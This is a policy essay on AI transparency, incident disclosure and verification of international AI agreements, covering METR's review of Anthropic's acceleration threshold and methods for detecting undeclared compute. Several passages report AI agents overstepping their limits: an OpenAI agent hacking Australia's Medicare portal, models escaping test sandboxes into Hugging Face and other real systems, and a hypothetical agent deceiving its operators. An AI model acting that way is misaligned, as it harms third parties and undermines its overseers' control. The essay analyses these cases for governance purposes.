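California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each major new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the term is narrowly defined and mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A company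 can remove trade secrets from what it publishes if it describes what it removed and why, as far as it can, and keeps the full version for five years.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

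The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, is voluntary. Twenty organisations answered its questionnaire in the first round, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

These duties have not clearly made companies more open. Developers scored an average of 37 points out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The 2025 edition used different criteria and added new companies, so the fall may overstate any real change. Scores that year ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies earn points for disclosing information, and a false figure could score as well as a true one.

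### A figure just under the threshold

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help develop their successors. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote this threshold itself, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an update to it among the changes since the previous edition.

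In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

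The public statement was accurate on that indicator, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Auditors in Gujarat also favoured readings just within a limit. However, a single figure is not enough to establish a pattern, and Anthropic itself gave METR the document that revealed the difference.

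In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since then. On the report's own evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked on the acceleration question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR could therefore check the records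 it received more easily than it could establish that nothing was missing.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with substantial uncertainty.

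Outsiders would have struggled to reach this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once internal models are included. METR knew when most employees had gained access to each model, including one that Anthropic never released.

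Readers had to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. An earlier, smaller review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had weaker terms. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

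In early November, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. With that wording, Anthropic avoided conceding that the August statement was wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a stronger reason to be candid there than in a safety report.

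Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report on 27 November. Replying for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the report because the redacted material was commercially sensitive. White acknowledged that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, answered the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public but not from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne has a point, since Anthropic had already shown the evidence to one outsider, although a company that chooses its outsider can first judge how well that outsider keeps secrets.

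### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, hacked the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach.

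| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
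| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The time needed for that review can explain the first 54 days of delay but not the next 29, when OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach. The company then wrote to an address meant for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability" that its model had found. It said the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. It also offered to brief the agency's security staff.

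Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" and raised the delay with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. The government was responsible for nine days of the delay, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

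Still, Services Australia apparently had not noticed the breach, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet. The company reported it even though the probability of detection, p in the earlier model, was low. Because nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not have required a report, and any report under that law would have gone to California.

### Incidents that companies published themselves

In another case, OpenAI had more reason to expect discovery, because the technology company affected could have investigated the intrusion and published its own account. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the models were being tested on their hacking ability.

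Anthropic's first disclosure of this kind came nine days later. By 9 September it had described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. British government testers reported a separate case. CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission led its rivals to search their records or made disclosure less embarrassing.

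OpenAI went on to publish 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *Fortune*. In its August risk report, Anthropic also volunteered that it had earlier failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a type of automated filter, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company revised its past rating for one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had revealed without having to, assuming it was not leaving out the worst.

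Outsiders cannot test that assumption by counting disclosures. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents. One searches all its logs and publishes 20, while the other searches a tenth of them and publishes the two it finds. Both are honest about what they know, but the more careful company looks ten times worse. A third company that found all 20 and published only two would look the same as the second.

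The companies that disclosed incidents also drew scrutiny from regulators. Australia set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach, which strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Euronews reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

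Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these tests, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A test meant for a closed environment that reaches a real company's servers by mistake doesn't clearly fall inside or outside the exemption. If the lawyers are right, the law applies least before release, when developers know most about a new model and outsiders know least. If the Commission does have this power and imposes heavy fines, other companies may be less willing to search their logs, unless it also penalises those that fail to search.

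### From companies to states

Anthropic withheld evidence because competitors could have used it to catch up. A government would have the same reason and military ones too, so exposure would usually harm it more (a higher d), and it would probably redact more.

Reporting delays would also matter more in an AI agreement than in most treaties. Under the Paris Agreement, states report every two years and a review can take another year. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. At that pace, a developer could build a model, use it internally and replace it before a report on the Paris schedule reached anyone.

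The companies' most promising practice is giving an outside reviewer access to internal material. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so rivals have been willing to show sensitive material to the same outsider. States could copy the rule that lets METR reveal when a company has redacted something important, and could also let the reviewer reveal when the host has refused a request. But each company invited METR in and could stop cooperating. Rival governments would also have to agree on a reviewer, whereas Anthropic did not need its competitors' approval to work with METR.

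Companies also face pressure that states do not. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. No foreign parliament can subpoena a government's AI laboratory, and that government can make it a crime for the laboratory's staff to answer.

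## Classified AI programmes and what they would leave out of a report

A government with secret AI work might not have to lie in its reports, because the agreement might exempt that work. Leaving out an exempt programme follows the rules, so it does not count as concealment. Two major legal instruments on AI already contain such exemptions.

### Exemptions in existing law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. According to its preamble, the Act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, and military systems that the police later adopt. A company therefore cannot exempt its chatbot by also selling it to a defence ministry. But if the ministry adapts the chatbot and uses its own version only for intelligence work, that version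 is exempt.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, is closer to the treaties described so far because its parties must report periodically on how they apply it. However, Article 3 states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It also states that a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A government could choose to report on its intelligence agencies' AI, but the other parties could not require it to.

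Both exclusions come mostly from general limits on each institution's powers rather than from concerns about AI. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its remit. A security agreement between military powers would not be bound by these limits, though its negotiators might well want similar ones.

An exclusion also hides more than a redaction. A company that removes a trade secret from a report under California's SB 53 has to describe what it removed, but a state whose military work is outside a treaty doesn't have to indicate that it left anything out.

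### The unpublished American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

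Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so companies may still feel pressure to take part.

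There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A list of hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. These reasons apply less obviously to the framework that sets out how the reviews work, which officials finished by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified at that point, but the framework was not.

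Officials still refused to publish the White House's AI framework. They briefed a handful of companies on 4 August, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that other firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

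The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Most were messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the exemption for classified information. The framework had reportedly been unclassified in August, and the government has not publicly explained the difference.

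The government also appears to be publishing less about its tests. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body that tests advanced models, to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

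All of this secrecy is domestic and breaks no AI treaty, but it could limit what the United States could offer in one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, says it is unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer might be unable to let an international reviewer test a covered model.

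A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It provides for a classified annex, a plan for AI computing facilities with "high security requirements", and standard test methods at "appropriate classification levels". Agencies are to rely mainly on commercial or open-source models, but may develop their own where a commercial product is unsuitable. The memorandum shows that the United States plans to expand its classified AI work, but does not reveal the scale.

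### When a company's research becomes sensitive

Civilian research can also become secret after it has begun. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

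The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The NSA then said that it was not slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Whether or not the NSA asked for a pause, the companies acknowledge that the government had a say in what the public learned about a private discovery.

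An AI agreement that exempted classified work would need a rule for research that starts in a company and becomes classified later. Otherwise a government could leave an awkward result out of its next report by classifying it.

### What outsiders know about China

Outsiders know much less about Chinese military AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a model an institute builds only for its own use. Researchers at Georgetown University learned something about military demand from nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. However, they could study only purchases with a public record, and the most sensitive ones probably have none.

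The longer list of known American omissions does not show that the United States hides more. American officials publish orders that mention classified annexes, and a nonprofit can sue for the records and get an index of what the government is withholding. Nobody can realistically sue the Chinese army for its records. Chinese analysts can also work from American documents. Fudan University (2026), for example, published an analysis of the June order and memorandum less than three weeks after the second appeared.

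### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to share some information about AI. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. After the summit the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence") and a dialogue whose next round was due by November.

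China's one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It confirmed the channel and the dialogue but referred to artificial intelligence rather than super intelligence. The public statements do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of* that the summit also produced no formal AI agreement.

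In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk that an accident escalates. She argues that they are not arms control, since they do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power, or include any means of enforcement or verification.

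The channel could still be useful when a state gains by reporting an incident. Suppose an American military AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. China may detect the intrusion and take it for an attack, so the United States has a strong reason to explain quickly. It has no such reason to report an agent that deceived its operators inside a classified laboratory, although that incident might matter more for safety. Neither side can check the other's account, so China could not easily tell an accident from an attack that the United States falsely called an accident.

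### A hypothetical annual declaration

A hypothetical state has promised to declare five things each year: its AI chips, data centres, large training runs, evaluations of its most capable models, and serious incidents. The agreement exempts classified work, and the state does not have to mark what it leaves out.

| Line | Actual | Declared | Would the declared part look complete? | Could a reviewer notice the gap? |
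|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 | Yes | Possibly, from suppliers' sales records |
| Data centres | 40 | 37 | Yes | Only with outside evidence of a building |
| Large training runs | 12 | 10 | Yes | Probably not |
| Evaluations | 30 | 22 | Not if every hacking test is missing | Yes, but not the results |
| Incidents | 20 | 16 | Yes | Only if someone outside was affected |

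The classified programme leaves half a million chips belonging to defence and intelligence agencies out of the state's declaration. If the state imports its chips, a reviewer could compare the declaration with suppliers' records, much as trade statistics can expose missing coal. But chips break, sit in warehouses and change hands, which makes the current stock hard to estimate. If the reviewer can estimate it only to within 15%, a 10% gap doesn't prove that the state left any chips out. A state that makes its own chips could also classify the factory's deliveries to the armed forces.

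**Data centres.** The state leaves three high-security sites off the list. The declaration remains consistent because the declared sites hold an average of about 122,000 chips each, close to the true average of 125,000. A classified hall inside a commercial data centre would be even harder to notice, since the state would list the building and understate only its capacity.

The state leaves two training runs on classified hardware out of its report. It could also hide a run on declared chips by recording it as ordinary customer use. A run on 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 9 million chip-days, about half of one per cent of the roughly 1.64 billion that 4.5 million chips provide in a year. If an agency adapts a commercial model, as NSPM-11 encourages, the extra training may be too small to report as a large run, and only the company's original run would appear in the report.

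The state removes eight classified tests of hacking ability from its declaration. A reviewer who had read about a model's hacking skill in the news but found no hacking tests in the declaration would know that something was missing, but not how the model scored or where the government had set its threshold. If the state declared a few harmless hacking tests and withheld the rest, the reviewer would lose even this clue.

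The state's incident count would leave out four failures in classified systems, making the state look safer than it is. As with company disclosures, a low count could also mean that nobody looked for failures.

If the state had to enter "withheld" wherever it left something out, as states enter "C" for confidential data in climate inventories, the reviewer would at least know which lines were incomplete. A rival who read "three sites withheld" would know how many to look for, so the state would probably resist giving a number. It might accept a single statement that exempt facilities exist, which is already public in the American case.

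### The argument that secrecy defeats reporting

The example suggests a broader argument against relying on declarations for AI. It has three parts.

States would lose most by reporting the AI work that matters most. A model that can break encryption or plan military operations is both valuable to its owner and dangerous to others, and a rival could use information about it to catch up or prepare a defence. If d is the harm a state suffers from exposure and s is the added penalty for being caught concealing, the state does better by reporting honestly only when the probability of detection is at least d/(s + d). That threshold approaches certainty as d grows, so declarations would be less reliable for the work that other states fear than for ordinary commercial work.

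This argument is convincing for a mature military programme, but it assumes that the most advanced work happens inside one, and much of that work now seems to happen in companies. NSPM-11 directs agencies to give national security staff models as capable as those the public can use, which implies that many of them have been using weaker ones. A declaration that covered companies properly would therefore include some of the most dangerous models in the world. That could change if governments take closer control of the leading developers or buy enough chips to compete with them.

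Military and civilian AI use the same hardware. An inspector who checks a commercial data centre may learn about a defence customer's work there, so a government may restrict access to civilian sites as well. The government could also remove a project from its declaration by changing the customer, while keeping the work on the same chips. The Soviet Union hid weapons work in nominally civilian institutes, and military AI work would need even less disguise because it can run on the same chips as civilian work.

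But shared hardware also helps reviewers, who would not need to know what each chip was for if an agreement limited the total number. The exemption creates much of the difficulty, because whether a chip counts then depends on its purpose. A state might agree to include military chips in a national total while keeping their location and use secret.

Finally, one side's exemption gives the other a reason to want the same. Suppose two states each have 5 million chips and exempt half a million of them. Neither knows the other's figure, and each fears it could be as high as a million. If both match the figure they fear, each will exempt a million chips, and the exempt share will rise from 10% to 20% even though neither has lied.

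There is some evidence of this reasoning. NSPM-11 cites competitors' military and intelligence AI as one reason for faster adoption, and it orders American intelligence agencies to prioritise studying foreign AI. However, it does not cite foreign secrecy as a reason for American secrecy. A state with good intelligence about its rival might also feel less need to match the most it imagines that rival could have. Negotiators could also limit the growth by capping the exempt share.

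### Replies to the argument

A declaration that leaves out military programmes can still bind civilian developers. If every company had to declare its large training runs, foreign governments would learn about most commercial development, and a company that hid a run would be breaking its own country's law. The main danger is that companies would take defence contracts to move sensitive projects into the exempt category. A rule like the EU's, which exempts only models that serve "exclusively" military purposes, would help, because a model that also had civilian customers would not qualify. Someone would still have to check that an exempt model's use was exclusively military, and a government may not want its regulators questioning the defence ministry.

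Another reply is that states could declare classified work confidentially. Reporting would then expose them to less harm, so a smaller chance of detection would be enough to make honesty worthwhile. The June order applies a similar idea at home by promising to protect the secrets of companies that show their models to the government. Yet the same government has refused to show a seven-page framework to its own citizens, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It would hardly give an international body a list of its secret data centres unless it had great confidence in that body's security.

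A state could instead file its declaration in encrypted form and later unlock only the entries that inspectors choose. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed such a system for nuclear weapons declarations in 2019. The state could not change its answers after an inspector became suspicious, but it would not have to reveal them all. It could still leave a data centre off the encrypted list from the start, so the method is better at protecting secrets than at showing that a declaration is complete.

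Some states may also want a rival to know how strong they are, because a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. A government that reveals an impressive AI system may discourage an attack or improve its position in negotiations. But states that advertise their strength usually hide details and weaknesses, and without verification they can exaggerate. Some capabilities lose their value once others know about them. If a rival learns that a state can break a particular kind of encryption, it will switch to another.

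On 2 December the American government urged a move to newer encryption and referred to the weaknesses that the companies had found, without publishing the methods. It revealed that a capability existed because the people running its own networks needed the warning. A state might disclose a dangerous AI capability in an international report for the same reason. It would be less willing under an agreement that capped computing power or banned certain models, because revealing that it was over the limit would mean admitting a violation.

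## Detecting AI development that has not been declared

A state that left a project out of its AI declaration would be counting on nobody else finding it. Nobody has measured the probability of detection, p, because no agreement yet requires such declarations and no inspectors have had to search for a project that a state was hiding. The evidence on p comes from feasibility studies, in which researchers work out what a method ought to detect.

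*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early catalogue of ten methods. A state could use five of them without its rival's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two rely on chips that report their own location or use. The main sources of evidence would contradict different lines of a declaration like the earlier hypothetical one.

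| Source of evidence | What it could contradict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | The number of chips | Chips already sold are hard to trace |
| Power and heat | The size of a data centre, or a claim that a building is something else | Small sites look like ordinary businesses |
| Satellite images | The list of data centres | They do not show what the computers are doing |
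| Inspections | The chips at a site and the work they have done | Inspectors need access and an idea of where to look |
| Intelligence | Any line | The state that has the evidence may keep it secret |
| Whistleblowers | Any line, including training runs and incidents | Few people may know, and they may be loyal or afraid |

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for hidden buildings. One reason is that a state could divide a large training run among many small sites. Suppose a run needs 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The state could put 5,000 at each of 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American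 homes, which is probably too little to reveal it. Splitting the run would make training less efficient, but a government could afford to pay 30% more.

Most data centres have little to do with AI. In the figures Scher and Thiergart cite, other work used more than 80% of the industry's power. Some data centres also run classified government networks. Inspecting every medium-sized data centre would cause a great deal of political trouble and find only a small number of relevant chips. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit if they checked the factories that make these chips, since there are fewer than 20.

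Factory records could also reveal what a state left out of its declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Suppose factory records show that a state received 5 million chips, and inspectors ask to see 50 of them. If the state has moved half a million to undeclared sites, the chance that all 50 are where the state declared them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it has moved only 10,000, the chance is about 90%, and inspectors would have to check about 1,500 chips for a 95% chance of finding one missing.

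The inspectors must choose the chips from the factory's list. If they chose from the state's own declaration, they would learn only that the declared chips exist.

Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for ten training runs of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites.

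New chips should be easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. But a state with its own known factories would have to let inspectors in or allow them to verify deliveries another way. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of printing machines. That would limit how many chips a state could plausibly hide, but it wouldn't show where they went.

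### How small a site can be and still stand out

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment can give it away. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this clue fades as a site gets smaller:

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size |
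| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one small trial, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state with something to hide would try to disguise the signs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that researchers have done little work on deliberate concealment.

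Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant demand of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. A site that uses 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The records usually belong to a utility in the suspected state, so a foreign government would need that state's cooperation or a spy to obtain them.

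A visible data centre may still hold an undeclared project. Epoch AI notes that AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret arrangements, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A satellite image could therefore disprove a state's claim to have 37 data centres without casting doubt on its claim to have done ten large training runs.

These limits will matter more as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four. Developers with more chips would also improve, so a small hidden project might remain behind the leaders. That would reassure a government that mainly feared losing its lead, but not one that feared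 a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon.

### Insiders and inspectors

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. These methods need little new technology, and AI projects have employed many people who might notice a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others, such as the workers who build and maintain the data centres.

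Suppose each of 287 people has a 0.5% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995²⁸⁷, or about 76%. With only 20 people, it falls to about 10%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 0.5% is far too high for a closed state. The programme employed at least 25,000 people at its peak, and 16 years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. If he was the only insider to expose it in that time, and the average staff was half the peak, the rate was about one disclosure for every 200,000 person-years. At that rate, a laboratory with 300 staff would go more than 600 years, on average, between disclosures. This is a crude calculation from a single case, but it shows how much the rate depends on whether people feel able to speak.

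Several proposals aim to make whistleblowing safer or more rewarding. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe how three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

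Baker and colleagues would also let employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence, since an engineer who does not know what the company declared cannot tell that it is false. Verifiers would regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not stop them from reporting just by blocking their messages. These measures would work best at declared laboratories. A state would be unlikely to send staff from a secret laboratory to meet the verifiers, although someone who had worked at both a secret and a declared laboratory might tell them about the secret one.

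Inspectors could follow up a tip if the agreement gave them the right to arrive at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has used this power, so it is hard to know how well it would work against a state determined to delay.

An inspection can also come too late. If intelligence agencies have a 50% chance of finding a project within a year, and their chance of finding a still-hidden project is the same each day, they have only about a 16% chance of finding it during a 90-day training run. Once the developer has copied the finished model elsewhere, closing the data centre will not remove it. Daley therefore argues that an agreement needs monitoring during training and a rapid way to challenge a suspicious run.

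### Confirming a claim without seeing the data

States might accept closer monitoring if inspectors could check a declaration without learning the secrets behind it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how this could work.

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips and promises that no training run there will use more than 300,000 chip-days. In 90 days, the chips can do 900,000 chip-days of work. As each job runs, equipment that both sides have inspected passes the job's records through a mathematical function, which produces a short string of characters called a cryptographic commitment. The inspectors receive only this string and cannot work out the records from it. If the state later changes the records, they will no longer match the string.

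After 90 days, the state loads the records into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. A computer there checks them against the strings. It could also repeat randomly chosen parts of the training, as Baker and colleagues suggest, to test whether the records were true. Suppose the computer finds four runs of 250,000, 250,000, 200,000 and 150,000 chip-days. No run broke the limit, and the 50,000 chip-days left unexplained are too few for a prohibited run. The inspectors learn that the data centre complied without learning anything about the models.

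If the state has another 10,000 chips in a building it never declared, no commitments exist for their work, so the neutral computer returns the same result. Similarly, the accounts at a declared nuclear plant can balance while undeclared uranium sits elsewhere.

Chips that stopped working without regular permission would address this gap, because nobody could use an undeclared one for long. But the locks would have to withstand attack by a government that possessed the chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and calculate that replacing 4 million of them could cost $120 billion. The commitments also depend on sound cryptography. Scher and Thiergart warned that advanced AI might break currently trusted methods. This seems more plausible now that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some widely used encryption. The companies have not published those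 weaknesses, so it is unclear whether the flaws would affect such commitments.

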